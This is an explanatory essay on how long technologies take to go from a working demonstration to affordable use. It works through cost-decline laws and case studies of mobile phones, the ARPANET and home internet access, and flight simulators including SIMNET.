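# How Long Technologies Take to Go from Working Demonstration to Affordable Use

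## What the lag is and how to measure it

Many technologies work for years before most of the people who want them can afford them. The American radio maker Motorola, for example, demonstrated a working handheld cellular phone in New York City on 3 April 1973, according to Motorola Solutions' company history, *Cell Phone Development*. The phone went on general sale ten years later. The first commercial call was made in Chicago in October 1983, and the handset cost nearly $4,000, according to NBC Chicago's *Mr. Watson* (2008). Service cost another $50 a month, plus 40 cents a minute at peak times. By the end of 1995, the average American subscriber's monthly bill was $51, including calls, according to industry figures in the US Census Bureau's *Telephone Systems* (2008).

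Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can show a system doing a task at a cost that no customer would pay. Forecasters then have to judge whether the cost will fall far enough for the system to spread, and how soon. Older technologies offer some guidance if people measure the same interval for each one, but often they don't. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks blames many badly wrong predictions on people who switch from one time scale to another without noticing.

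### Three different waits

The lag excludes the years between when an invention becomes possible and when someone first builds it, because until then there is no cost to track. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on an economics blog, describes a survey in which the writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to estimate how early people could have made each of a wide range of inventions. Engines with enough power for their weight to fly an airplane appeared around 1880, which made powered flight feasible by the late 1880s, about fifteen years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Most inventions in the survey came fairly soon after they became possible, though the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late.

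The lag starts with a demonstration, the first public or documented occasion on which a technology does a given job, whatever the cost. It ends when the price falls to an affordability threshold, the price at which a named group of buyers would choose the technology over what they use now.

After that comes the adoption delay, the years between affordability and wide use. If $51 a month counts as affordable for American households, mobile service had become affordable by the end of 1995, when the country had 34 million subscribers. Seven years later the number of subscribers equalled about 49% of the population, according to a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) report that Converge Digest summarised. In survey data published by the FCC, households with a landline spent an average of $7 a month on wireless service in 1995 and $35 in 2002. At the average bills of the time, $7 would pay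 for about one subscription per seven households, and $35 for about five subscriptions per seven households.

Brooks thinks long delays are normal, even for software, which costs nothing to copy. He says a well-engineered product typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption, because some businesses wait to see how others fare and some dislike changing how they work. He supports the figure with the history of the Unix and Linux operating systems, which is thin evidence for a general rule. He also counts from the finished product, so his 20 years can include years when the price was still too high. The mobile phone took 19 years to reach half the population by his way of counting, but its adoption delay was only seven years by the stricter definition.

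Commercial availability also does not guarantee wide use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that only 20% of the energy technologies on the market in 2020 have since moved closer to wide deployment. Some of the others may have stalled because they still cost too much.

### Where the count starts and stops

At least four dates could mark the start of the lag for the mobile phone. The earliest is 1946, when radiotelephone service for cars began in the United States. IEEE-USA, an American engineers' organisation, describes early equipment that weighed eighty pounds and drew enough power to dim the headlights, but it did let people make calls from a car. If the phone has to be one that a person can carry, the date is 1973. If it has to have customers outside the laboratory, the date could be 1977, when regulators licensed a trial of Motorola's system in the Baltimore and Washington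 area, or 1983, when general sale began.

| Starting event | Years to general sale of a handheld phone (1983) | Years to an average bill of $51 (1995) |
|---|---|---|
| Car telephone service, 1946 | 37 | 49 |
| Handheld prototype, 1973 | 10 | 22 |
| Licensed trial, 1977 | 6 | 18 |
| General sale, 1983 | 0 | 12 |

The calculated lags range from zero to half a century, and the arithmetic is correct in every case. For the handheld phone, the 1973 date best fits the definition of a demonstration.

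Measuring the lag from an early start makes costs harder to compare. Korzekwa (2022) argues in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, written for the research group AI Impacts, that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, for example, took a whole day to carry a message the length of a couple of tweets and failed completely after three weeks. Korzekwa offers this pattern as an impression from cases the group had collected for another purpose, without a statistical test, and names the first nuclear weapon as a clear exception. Where the pattern holds, engineers spend part of the lag making the technology work properly, so the prototype's cost and the later product's price are for two different goods.

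When the lag ends depends on whose budget sets the threshold. In Chicago the new service attracted 12,000 subscribers in its first year despite its high price. Such buyers form a niche market, a small group who will pay a high price early because the alternatives work poorly for them. The lag for these buyers was ten years. For households it was 22 years at the $51 threshold, and it would be longer for a household that would pay only $30.

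A firm's threshold depends on what the technology earns or saves for it. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* makes this point about AI systems that work but cost more than they earn or save. Adapting a general system to a specialised job has a large upfront cost, so a firm that can spread that cost over many uses may find a system affordable when a smaller firm does not.

Buyers must also be able to get a technology at the stated price. Early car telephone service was expensive, at $15 a month plus 30 to 40 cents per local call ($175 a month plus calls in 2012 dollars), but it was also hard to get. The available radio channels could carry so few calls that, even after improvements in 1965, Bell System officials rationed the service to 40,000 subscribers.

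### What the price has to cover

Inflation is the easiest correction to make, but it is easy to forget. The 1983 handset sold for $3,995, which TechSpot converts to more than $12,500 in 2025 dollars. The handset cost ten times as much as a $400 phone bought in 2025 before adjusting for inflation, and about 31 times as much after. Forecasters need the second figure to know how far the price fell relative to other prices.

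Changes in quality are harder to account for, and they can reverse the conclusion. In *Getting Smart About Phones*, Aizcorbe, Byrne and Sichel (2019) estimated how much buyers paid for features such as storage and processor speed, and used those estimates to compare the prices of phones of equal quality. The average price of a mobile phone in the United States stayed roughly flat between 2010 and 2018, while the price of a phone of constant quality fell by 17% a year. At that rate, a phone that cost $400 in 2010 would have cost about $90 eight years later. The constant-quality price is the better measure of when a given capability becomes cheap, while the average price is better for estimating what people will actually spend.

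Official statistics can miss a new product in the years when its price matters most. NBER's *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward* (1997) reports economist Jerry Hausman's finding that the US consumer price index still left out mobile service when the country had 40 million subscribers. The official index showed telecommunications prices rising by about 1% a year from 1988. When Hausman included mobile service, the index fell by 1.3% a year.

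A measure of affordability should also distinguish the price of a component from the price of the whole service. WGBH (2016) describes an early customer who paid $3,300 for a car phone, when service cost about $2,000 a year on average. Over three years, the phone would account for little more than a third of the roughly $9,300 total. Later, phone prices understated what customers paid for the hardware, because American carriers sold phones at a discount and recovered the money through monthly charges. Aizcorbe and colleagues estimate that from 2010 to 2017 about 28% of spending on wireless plans paid for handsets.

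The same problem arises in heavy industry. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the full cost of American coal power from its components. Between 1902 and 1970, the cost of building a plant, per unit of capacity, fell by a factor of 5.4. That accounted for only 12% of the fall in the cost of electricity, while better fuel efficiency accounted for 55%. These shares are approximate because each improvement changes how much the others matter, but tracking construction costs alone would have missed most of the fall.

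### Two laws of falling cost

Gordon Moore, later chief executive of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers have since found that the costs of many other products fall in a similar way, usually more slowly. A cost that falls by a roughly constant percentage each year follows a Moore-type decline. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write it as

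p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

where p(0) is the starting cost, t is the number of years and μ is the rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. For working out a lag it helps to use the annual factor of decline, f = e^(−μ), the number by which to divide the cost each year. A cost that halves every two years has f = √2, or about 1.41, which is a fall of 29% a year.

Wright's law ties cost to production instead of the calendar. In 1936 Theodore Wright studied airplane manufacturing and found that the cost of a given design fell steadily as the factory built more of them. Workers got used to the processes and materials and had better tools, according to the summary of Wright's reasoning in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, give the standard form, which amounts to

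c(z) = c(z₀) × (z / z₀)^(−α)

where z is cumulative production (every unit made so far), z₀ is its starting value and α is Wright's exponent. Now double production, so that z = 2z₀. The cost becomes 2^(−α) times what it was, whatever the starting point. The learning rate, the percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production, is therefore

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−α)

An exponent of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%. Way and colleagues cite a 1984 review in which the vast majority of learning rates lay between 5% and 40%. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have exponents near zero, meaning that producers have extracted enormous quantities without making them much cheaper over the long run.

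Across that range, the production needed for a given cost reduction varies enormously. At a learning rate of 40%, cutting a cost a hundredfold takes about nine doublings of cumulative production, or some 500 times the starting total. At 20% it takes about 21 doublings, or well over a million times the starting total. At 5% it takes about 90, which no industry will ever manage. A forecaster using Wright's law therefore has to ask who will buy those units while they are still expensive, which is why niche markets matter so much.

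The two laws often yield the same forecast. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, Wright's law implies a Moore-type decline with μ = −αg, a result that *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) credits to a 1979 paper by Sahal. With a 20% learning rate and production that doubles every two years, cost falls by about 11% a year. The forecasts differ when the growth rate of production changes. If production stops, cost stops falling under Wright's law but keeps falling under a Moore-type trend. In historical tests, the two laws have been about equally accurate.

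### The basic estimate

A Moore-type decline leads directly to an estimate of the lag. After T years the cost has fallen to p(0) / f^T. Set that equal to the threshold, take logarithms of both sides and solve for T:

years to affordability = ln(starting cost / threshold) / ln(annual factor of decline)

A hypothetical device costs $1,000 per use, but buyers will pay only $10, so the cost has to fall by a factor of 100. If the cost falls by a factor of f each year, the wait in years is ln(100)/ln(f), where ln(100) is 4.61. If the cost halves every two years, ln(f) is 0.347 and the wait is about 13 years. If it falls fivefold each year, ln(f) is 1.61 and the wait is about 3 years.

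Here, an error in the price threshold changes the estimated wait less than an error in the rate of decline. If buyers want a price of $1, the gap is ten times as wide, but at the slower rate of decline, with the cost halving every two years, the wait only grows from 13 years to 20. If the cost halves every four years instead, the original wait doubles to 27 years.

The formula holds only if the price starts falling at once, keeps falling at the same rate and does not reach a floor. The mobile phone did not meet the first condition, because Motorola spent the decade after 1973 building a network and seeking approval, and the phone had no retail price during that time. A forecaster who expects such a pause should add its length to the estimate.

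Rates also change. The average American mobile bill fell from $80.90 in 1990 to $51.00 in 1995, almost 9% a year. At that rate it would have reached $32 in 2000, but it was $45 that year and back above $50 in 2006. However, a bill measures spending, and customers were getting more for their money, as the average call lengthened from 2.15 minutes in 1995 to 3.03 in 2006. McNerney and colleagues point to a similar break in the price of Ford's Model T, which followed Wright's law well from 1909 until production ended, after which Ford made better cars that cost more. They conclude that an extrapolation may hold only while the product has to meet fixed performance criteria. In the other direction, Korzekwa observes that progress often speeds up after a first version appears, because so many easy improvements remain.

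A floor, meaning a part of the cost that never falls, causes the largest error in the estimate. American coal plants raised their efficiency from below 3% to about a third by the 1960s and then stopped improving. After that, the price of coal, which has no long-term downward trend, set a lower limit on the cost of their electricity. Subtracting the floor from both the starting cost and the threshold before taking the logarithm corrects for it. For the invented device, a floor of $8 per use lengthens the wait from 13 years to 18, and a floor of $12 means the price never reaches $10.

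## Networked computing, from the ARPANET to home internet access

On 9 December 1968, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave a demonstration in San Francisco in which he edited text on a large screen, followed links between documents and worked on a shared page with colleagues some 30 miles away. He used a mouse, which his group had invented. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) built the ARPANET to link research computers it was already paying for. Two computers made the first connection over the network on 29 October 1969, according to the Computer History Museum's *ARPANET*. Half of American households had internet access at home by 2001.

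Engelbart showed what people might do with a networked computer, but he linked only his own terminals to his own machine. The ARPANET joined computers of different makes at separate institutions, so 1969 is the better date for the demonstration. One could also argue for 1966, when Lawrence Roberts, who later ran the ARPANET project, connected a computer in Massachusetts to one in California. Roberts (1995) recalls in *The ARPANET & Computer Networks* that the computers worked together easily, but the dialled telephone line between them was too slow and unreliable to be useful.

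### What a connection required

A telephone call holds a line open even while nobody is speaking. Computers send data in short bursts, and Roberts (1978), in *The evolution of packet switching*, estimated that they waste 90% or more of a line held open this way. Packet switching lets many users share the line. Small computers cut each message into blocks of up to about a thousand bits, called packets, and label each packet with its destination. Every computer along the route reads the label, checks for errors and passes the packet on by the fastest line available. The last one puts the message back together.

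On the ARPANET these small computers were called Interface Message Processors (IMPs). Each site needed one, along with leased telephone lines to other sites and a host, the main computer that people actually wanted to use. One of the first IMPs cost $82,200, according to the Computer History Museum. Roberts (1974) gives $45,000 for a smaller model introduced in 1971. Baran, Caulkins and colleagues (1974), in *ARPANET Management Study*, used the lower price in an inventory of the whole network, which includes these entries for the University of Utah, one of the first four sites:

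| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| IMP | $45,000 |
| Two modem interfaces | $10,000 |
| Hardware to connect the host | $12,000 |
| Changes to the host's software | $20,000 |
| Two leased lines, to Illinois and Berkeley | $10,039 a month |
| Two modems | $850 a month |
| IMP maintenance | $420 a month |

The one-off costs add up to $87,000. Utah's fair share of the running costs would be about $6,300 a month, because each line also served the site at its far end. The connection therefore cost about $93,000 a year, with the one-off costs spread over five years and the host computer excluded. ARPA had asked Baran and colleagues to exclude the hosts, but they warned that the hosts were a much larger investment than the network.

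### Who paid

Utah did not pay most of this. Steve Crocker (2026), who managed programs at ARPA from 1971 to 1974, writes in *History of the Economics of the Internet?* that the agency paid directly for the lines, the IMPs and the management of the network. Each site paid for its own interface hardware and software changes, and nobody paid a monthly fee or a charge for use. Crocker was replying to someone who remembered institutions paying for their connections out of ARPA grants. He was in a better position to know, though he was writing more than fifty years later. In both versions, the money came from ARPA. The network engineer Jack Haverty (2026), also in *History of the Economics of the Internet?*, says that the builders worried a lot about efficiency but never about economics.

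A site's use of a free service doesn't show what it would have paid for it. Some sites did not want the ARPANET even for free. *ARPANET, Part 3*, a history of the network's construction, describes a 1967 meeting at which researchers objected to sharing their scarce computers and to writing the software needed to share them. They joined largely because ARPA controlled their funding.

Because the ARPANET itself was free to use, its early growth helps separate price from other obstacles. In the autumn of 1971, with 15 hosts online, traffic averaged 520 bits per second per site on lines that could carry 50,000, and much of it was test traffic. The hosts had only just received common software for communicating with one another, and anyone who wanted to use a distant computer still had to arrange an account and funding with its owners. In 1972 daily traffic rose from 100,000 packets to a million,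 by Roberts's figures, and by September 1973 it had reached 2.9 million. The number of IMPs grew much more slowly, from 15 in April 1971 to 40 in September 1973. Since the price stayed at zero, most of the growth in traffic must have come from better software and new uses, above all email.

ARPA itself could have bought more computers instead of paying for a network. In March 1973 Roberts calculated that the network's users were spending $2.0 million a year on remote computing, and estimated that equivalent local computing would have cost $6.1 million. The network cost another $3.5 million a year, so ARPA was spending $5.5 million in total, 9% less than the local computing would have cost. With a margin that small, the network may not have saved money, since some users would probably have done without the local computers. But the network was running at only a fifth of its capacity. With five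 times the traffic and the same savings per user, ARPA would have spent about $14 million a year instead of $30 million.

### When computing became cheaper than the lines

Packet switching uses extra computing to save line capacity. Roberts tried to work out when the savings on lines began to exceed the cost of the computing. By then he was president of Telenet, a company planning to sell packet switching to the public, so he had an interest in the answer. He compared the cost of leasing enough line to move a million bits 1,200 miles with the cost of processing the same data in the five IMPs it would typically pass through.

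| Year introduced | Leased lines, per million bits | IMP processing, per million bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $1.00 | |
| 1963 | $0.42 | |
| 1964 | $0.34 | |
| 1967 | $0.33 | |
| 1970 | | $0.168 |
| 1971 | | $0.102 |
| 1974 | | $0.026 (estimate) |
| 1974–76 | $0.11 (estimate) | |

Roberts calculated the computing cost by spreading the price of an IMP over 50 months, doubling it to cover operation and maintenance, and assuming that the machine worked 173 hours a month. An IMP priced at $100,000 therefore cost $4,000 a month, or 0.64 cents per second of use. Moving a million bits took 26.2 seconds of processing, which cost 16.8 cents.

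Roberts found that computing costs in general were falling tenfold every five years, which is a factor of 1.58, or 37%, a year. His IMP figures for 1970 to 1974 give almost exactly the same rate. He reported that leased-line costs were falling 11% a year, or tenfold in 22 years. These figures differ slightly, since a tenfold fall in 22 years is a factor of 1.11, or 10%, a year.

Roberts assigned the first IMP's cost of 16.8 cents to 1971, because machines get most of their use after the year they come out. With costs falling by a factor of 1.58 a year, it would have been 33 cents, the same as the price of the lines, in the middle of 1969. Roberts also dated the crossing to 1969, the year the ARPANET began.

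Line prices fell unevenly, dropping by two-thirds between 1960 and 1964 and then hardly changing for ten years, and the 11 cents in the last row was a forecast for a service that AT&T had not yet introduced. Even so, the date of the crossing is not very sensitive to errors in the data, because computing was getting cheaper so quickly that doubling its estimated cost would delay the crossing by less than two years.

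The crossing in 1969, when computing stopped being the larger part of the cost, may not explain why packet switching became worthwhile when it did. Packet switching could have been cheaper than ordinary circuits before then. Roberts puts the peak rate of data traffic at about eight times the average, so a circuit held open for one user costs about eight times as much per bit as a fully shared line. Packet switching is therefore cheaper as long as computing costs less than seven times as much as the shared line. On Roberts's trends, that was already true by about 1964 or 1965.

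The price of a whole machine may better explain the timing. A network needs a computer at every site, however little traffic the site has, and until the late 1960s computers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Minicomputers brought that down to tens of thousands. *ARPANET, Part 3* reports that IBM and Control Data, two of the largest computer makers, declined to bid for the IMP contract because they had no suitable small machine. Roberts also did the calculation only in 1974, once he knew packet switching worked. He says anyone could have done it in the mid-1960s by asking the right question, but nobody did, so it isn't an example of a successful forecast.

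The crossing is more useful for predicting what happens next. In 1974 moving a million bits cost about 43 cents, of which 33 cents went on lines. Even free computing would have cut the total by less than a quarter, so any larger saving had to come from cheaper lines. Roberts saw no sign of a breakthrough in lines on the ground and expected satellites to carry long-distance traffic cheaply. Optical fibre later carried most of that traffic instead.

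### The machine on the desk

Households also needed a computer. In 1973 Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto completed the Alto, a computer for one person with a mouse, windows and a network connection. The first one cost $12,000 to build and might have sold for $40,000 as a product, according to the Computer History Museum's *Xerox Alto*. Fong's *ARPA Does Windows* puts the cost of building each machine at more than $16,000. Xerox made nearly 2,000 and sold none. Apple's managers and engineers saw the Alto in 1979 and copied many of its ideas.

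| Machine | Year | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Xerox Alto | 1973 | about $40,000 (estimate) |
| Xerox Star | 1981 | $16,595 |
| Apple Lisa | 1983 | $9,995 |
| Apple Macintosh | 1984 | $2,495 |
| Macintosh Classic | 1990 | $999 |

From the Alto to the first Macintosh, the price fell by 22% a year, or 28% after inflation. If we start from the $12,000 it cost to build an Alto, the decline is 13% a year before inflation, but that compares Xerox's cost with Apple's retail price.

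Prices fell partly because the computers were less capable. The Macintosh cost a quarter as much as the Lisa had a year earlier, but it had an eighth of the memory and no hard disk. Its screen had about a third as many pixels as the Alto's, and it lacked the Alto's fast network connection. Buyers accepted these limitations at $2,495. A forecaster who considered only machines that matched the Alto in full would have missed this cheaper route to the same kind of use. But extending the 22% annual price decline from 1984 would have predicted a $1,000 Macintosh by the end of 1987, almost three years too early.

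Cheap computers also removed ARPA's original reason for building the network, which was to share expensive machines. Its 1973 savings came from that sharing. Once Roberts did all his computing on microcomputers, he could no longer save money by using a distant machine. By then people wanted the network to reach each other and find information.

### What departments and households paid

Telenet opened its public service in August 1975, giving institutions without ARPA funding a packet-switched network they could pay to use. A connection cost about $5,000, and packet charges brought the yearly total for a moderately busy university to about $20,000, according to the Naval Postgraduate School. An ARPANET connection cost roughly $90,000 a year around 1979, more than most computer science departments could afford. Telenet could still be expensive. Rice University used it from 1984 to 1987, and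 Almes (2012), in *Packet nets not connected to the ARPAnet*, recalls packet charges of about $4,000 a month when the network was congested.

Departments also needed someone to organise a shared service. In 1981 the National Science Foundation (NSF) committed nearly $5 million over five years to CSNET, a network for all computer science researchers. *The computer science research network CSNET* notes that the NSF division responsible had only $25 million a year to spend. Landweber explains that CSNET offered everything from full ARPANET functions to simple email relay, so a poorer department could buy less. In 1986 CSNET became self-supporting, with 165 universities and research laboratories as members. This is good evidence that departments could afford it, though industrial laboratories paid much higher dues than universities.

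The important changes for households came in the 1990s. The NSF had built a national backbone, NSFNET, which Living Internet credits with driving the internet's first explosive public growth. The NSF restricted commercial traffic on NSFNET until retiring it in April 1995. According to Haverty, the network providers that the NSF supported had to become "self-sufficient or die". The World Wide Web became public in 1991, and Mosaic, the first widely popular graphical browser, followed in 1993.

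Until late 1996 America Online, the largest American online service, charged $9.95 a month for five hours and $2.95 for each further hour. A household that spent an hour a day online would have paid about $84 a month. In December 1996 the company switched to $19.95 for unlimited use, which cut that household's bill by three-quarters. Two months later Compaq released a new home computer for $999. US Census Bureau surveys show how quickly households then came online:

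| Year | Households with a computer | Households with internet access |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8% | |
| 1997 | 37% | 18% |
| 2000 | 51% | 42% |
| 2001 | 56% | 50% |
| 2003 | 62% | 55% |

America Online raised its monthly price to $21.95 in 1998 and $23.90 in 2001, so cheaper subscriptions cannot explain the growth in home internet access after 1997. Cheaper computers probably helped, as many more homes had one. But the share of computer-owning homes that were online also rose, from about half in 1997 to 90% in 2001. Families that already had a computer now had more websites to visit and more friends with email addresses.

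### How long the lag was, and why

The lag depends heavily on the buyer, as it did for the mobile phone.

| Buyer | Threshold | Year crossed | Lag from 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA | Network and remote computing cost less than local computers | 1973 | 4 years |
| University computer science department | Members' fees cover the full cost of the service | 1986 | 17 years |
| Household | New computer under $1,000 and unlimited access for about $20 a month | 1997 | 28 years |

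It then took about four years for half of households to get online. The department's date is the latest that fits the evidence, since some departments would probably have paid the full cost a few years before CSNET's subsidy ended.

Lack of available services held departments back, as did price. They had no public packet network to join until 1975 and no shared service designed for them until CSNET. Those two gaps cover the first 12 of the 17 years, though a $90,000 connection would have kept most departments out for much of that time anyway.

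Price alone can explain why households waited until at least 1982, when the Commodore 64, a simple home computer, went on sale for $595. Graphical computers did not fall below $1,000 until 1985, when the Atari 520ST, which had a mouse and windows, went on sale for about $800 with a monochrome monitor. After that, a household could buy a machine but had little to connect it to. Most of the internet was closed to commercial services, and the web did not become public until 1991. Missing standards, commercial restrictions and a lack of content could account for at most 12 of the 28 years if households needed a graphical computer, and at most 15 if text was enough. The true figures are probably lower, because access charges and modem prices were falling over the same period.

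France's experience suggests that many people found a text-only network useful. In the early 1980s the French telephone administration began giving households free Minitel terminals, which they could use to search the telephone directory, book train tickets and send messages over a packet-switched network. Millions of French homes had one by 1990, when very few American homes used anything similar. Minitel shows that households would use a text network years before the web if someone else bought the terminal and the network had useful services from the start. Because the terminals were free, it does not show that households would have paid the full price.

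## Flight simulation, from military and airline machines to home computers

In 1929 Edwin Link of Binghamton, New York, built a mock cockpit that pitched and turned on organ bellows as a student moved the controls. The Link Trainer taught pilots to fly by instruments without leaving the ground. Buyers were sceptical at first. According to *The Dream of Flight*, a history of simulators and related computer games, use of the trainer grew rapidly with the military build-ups of the mid-1930s, and tens of thousands of pilots trained in it during the Second World War. The lag for air forces was therefore about six years.

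The first electronic simulator entered service in 1949. These machines connected a cockpit to an analog computer, which solved the aircraft's equations of motion as the pilot flew and moved the instrument needles to match. According to *Flight Simulators for Use in Air Traffic Control Studies* (1959), a survey by Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory for the US aviation regulator, a simulator for one of the new jet airliners, the Boeing 707 or Douglas DC-8, cost about $1 million. Most trainers that imitated a general class of aircraft cost between $100,000 and $300,000, and a view of the runway was an optional extra.

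### When an expensive simulator pays

A million-dollar simulator can be cheap compared with flying a real aircraft. *Cost-Effectiveness of Flight Simulators for Military Training* (Orlansky and String, 1977) compared the operating costs of the two for the US Defense Department, which spent $2.7 billion on flying in 1975. The median simulator cost $96 an hour to run, and the median aircraft cost $1,066. Where both figures were available for the same type of aircraft, the simulator typically cost about 12% as much to run. These figures exclude purchase prices and crew pay.

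A cheap hour is worth little if the pilot learns nothing from it, so Orlansky and String also compared how much flying time simulators saved. One of their measures was the transfer effectiveness ratio:

transfer effectiveness ratio = (flying hours needed without the simulator − flying hours needed with it) / simulator hours

A ratio of 0.5 means two hours in the simulator save one hour in the air. Across the training programmes reviewed, the ratio ranged from −0.4 to 1.9, with a median of 0.45. If a simulator costs 12% as much per hour to run as the aircraft, an extra hour in it covers its running cost if it saves at least 0.12 hours of flying.

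The savings shrink as students practise. In a 1973 experiment by Povenmire and Roscoe, student pilots spent up to 11 hours in a simple trainer while learning to fly a Piper Cherokee, a light aircraft. The trainer cost $16 an hour and the aircraft $22, including the instructor. Multiplying these rates by the hours that Orlansky and String report gives the total cost per student:

| Trainer hours | Flying hours needed to pass | Flying hours saved per extra trainer hour | Total cost |
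|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | | $999 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 1.7 | $935 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 0.41 | $961 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 0.17 | $1,010 |

Whether a simulator was affordable depended on the hourly cost of the aircraft it replaced. Three hours in the trainer saved money, but 11 hours cost more than using no trainer. All 11 hours would have been worthwhile if the aircraft had cost eight or nine times as much per hour as the trainer, as was typical in the military.

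The savings also have to cover the purchase price. On the median figures, an hour in a military simulator saved $480 of flying and cost $96, a net saving of $384. The median simulator ran for 37 hours a week, so it would have saved about $740,000 a year. A $3 million simulator, at the low end of the price range for large military aircraft and fighters, would have paid for itself in four years. This estimate is rough because the medians come from different samples, but it is close to the median payback of 3.8 years, before interest, that the Defense Department expected on 97 simulators it had bought or wanted to buy. Airlines ran their simulators for 100 to 125 hours a week, and at 110 hours the same machine would have paid for itself in less than a year and a half.

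How quickly a simulator pays for itself depends heavily on the cost of flying the aircraft. A Navy study found that a $4.2 million simulator for the P-3C, a patrol aircraft, would pay for itself in under two years if the aircraft cost $2,284 an hour to fly. Another Navy source put the hourly cost at $602, at which the simulator would take nine years to pay for itself. Orlansky and String could not explain the difference between the two hourly figures.

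The case for simulators was stronger at airlines. One airline spent $6.8 million on training in simulators and aircraft in 1976 and estimated that training in aircraft alone would have cost $32 million. Its simulators had cost $17.5 million, so on that estimate they paid for themselves in under nine months. However, the airline assumed that every simulator hour replaced a full hour of flying. If each had replaced only 0.45 hours, the median ratio, the payback time would still have been short, at about two years.

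### Why the view out of the window cost so much

Pilots need to see outside to practise landing or air combat. Early simulators moved a television camera over a scale model of the ground. The picture could be realistic, but according to Ohio State University's history of computer graphics, instructors could not easily vary the scene.

In August 1964 NASA installed a General Electric machine that calculated the view instead. Christianson's *History of Visual Systems in the Systems Engineering Simulator* describes it as the first device of its kind. It drew a flat, textured ground 30 times a second. In 1968 engineers added solid objects, but a scene could contain only 240 edges, and designers had to build it from a short catalogue of ready-made shapes. In 1976 NASA acquired a machine from the graphics company Evans & Sutherland that could draw 900 polygons (flat shapes with straight sides)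 25 times a second.

An image generator stores the landscape as polygons. For each picture, it discards the polygons outside the pilot's view, projects the rest onto the screen, shades them and hides any surface that lies behind another. It must then repeat this from a slightly different position, quickly enough that the pilot doesn't notice a delay. Ordinary computers of the time were too slow, so manufacturers built special circuits in small numbers. Khajenoori, Hannon and Bauer (1990), in *Low Cost Visual System For General Aviation Flight Simulation*, blamed this complexity and the small production runs for prices of $1 million to $7 million per installation.

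Orlansky and String list what the main parts of a flight simulator cost in 1977. A cockpit with its flight computer cost about $2 million, and a motion platform added $200,000 to $500,000. The visual system cost between $300,000 and $4.5 million, depending on what the pilot had to see. A three-window display that showed only night scenes cost $400,000, while one that also showed daylight cost $1.3 million.

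Some of the realism that buyers paid for did not improve training. Pilots who trained on a moving platform flew no better than those who trained on a fixed one. In one experiment, the trainer banked in the wrong direction half the time, at random, and none of the students remarked on it. In another, a cockpit made of plywood and photographs, with $35 of materials and 20 days of labour, taught pilots ground procedures just as effectively as an electronic trainer or the aircraft itself. These results apply to particular tasks, and Orlansky and String warned that motion might still matter for emergencies such as an engine failure on one side.

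In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Simulator Revolution* (1989), a General Electric manager estimated that the cost of a given simulator function was falling by about 10% a year. He still expected simulator prices to stay level, because military customers would choose better performance over lower prices. By the industry's rule of thumb, a customer would pay up to 90% of an aircraft's price for its simulator. One helicopter simulator then in development was going to cost more than $30 million.

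The price of a complete machine therefore fell little, if at all, over three decades. The $1 million that an airliner simulator cost in 1959 equals about $4.5 million in 1990 dollars, near the middle of Khajenoori and colleagues' range. The later machines did far more, so the price for the same quality had fallen, as it did for mobile phones. Forecasters had no good way to track that price. The US Army asked for a model that would predict an image generator's cost from its performance, but Suminski and Hulin (1980) concluded in *Computer Generated Imagery (CGI) Current Technology and Cost Measures* that a usable one was not feasible because manufacturers' designs differed too much.

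Buyers with simpler needs could pay much less. *Flight Simulators for Under $100,000* (Zyda, McGhee and colleagues, 1988) describes a simulator built at the Naval Postgraduate School around a Silicon Graphics workstation. The hardware had a list price of under $75,000, and three students wrote the software in less than six person-weeks. The simulator showed the view from a camera in the nose of a missile, which an operator steered from the ground. It drew 1,500 to 2,000 polygons three or four times a second, or at most 8,000 a second, compared with 22,500 for NASA's 1976 machine. The simulator could be cheap partly because its operator could tolerate a jerky picture, which would have been a serious problem for a pilot learning to land.

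### SIMNET and the choice of what to leave out

In 1978 Jack Thorpe, an Air Force captain and psychologist, proposed connecting simulators so crews could fight in the same imaginary battle. The Air Force showed little interest, partly because simulators threatened its flying hours. Thorpe took the idea to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the successor to the agency that had built the ARPANET. The project, called SIMNET, began in 1983. Its goal was to build simulators that cost one-hundredth as much as existing ones, according to *SIMNET*, an insider's account (Cosby, 1995).

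The Army became the main customer. Tank crews had to practise fighting as a group, and real exercises were expensive and tore up German farmland. A useful network needed dozens of simulators at each large base, and nobody would have bought that many at several million dollars each.

SIMNET's designers saved money by including only what a tank platoon or company needed to practise tactics. They called this selective fidelity or, more loosely, "the 60% solution". Miller, who managed the software work at the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman, writes in *SIMNET and Beyond* (2015) that they left out the tank's bilge-pump switch, for example, because it made no difference to tactics. Soldiers' comments often changed these decisions. For instance, the designers added a jiggle to the view and a rumble to the seats so crews could sense their speed and the type of ground.

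The crews gave up a lot of realism. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Planet Simnet* (1989) describes stations with no motion platform, in which tank crews could see only 3.5 kilometres. Thorpe compared the view to one through a dirty window. The stations could not teach anyone to drive a tank or fly an aircraft, so users had to know the basics already.

The picture was still the hardest part to make cheaply. A ground scene needed about 3,000 polygons per square kilometre, against perhaps 500 for the same land seen from the air, and trees, buildings and vehicles overlapped in the view. Engineers at Boeing had found a more efficient way to draw such scenes, but Boeing's managers declined to pursue it, so the engineers left and founded Delta Graphics. The SIMNET team aimed for 15 pictures a second. When a scene overloaded the machine, the designers could reduce the detail of vehicles or surface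 patterns but not the shape of the ground, because a simplified hill might reveal a tank hiding behind it. Cosby reports that the resulting image generators cost 30 to 50 times less than existing ones, which sold for millions of dollars.

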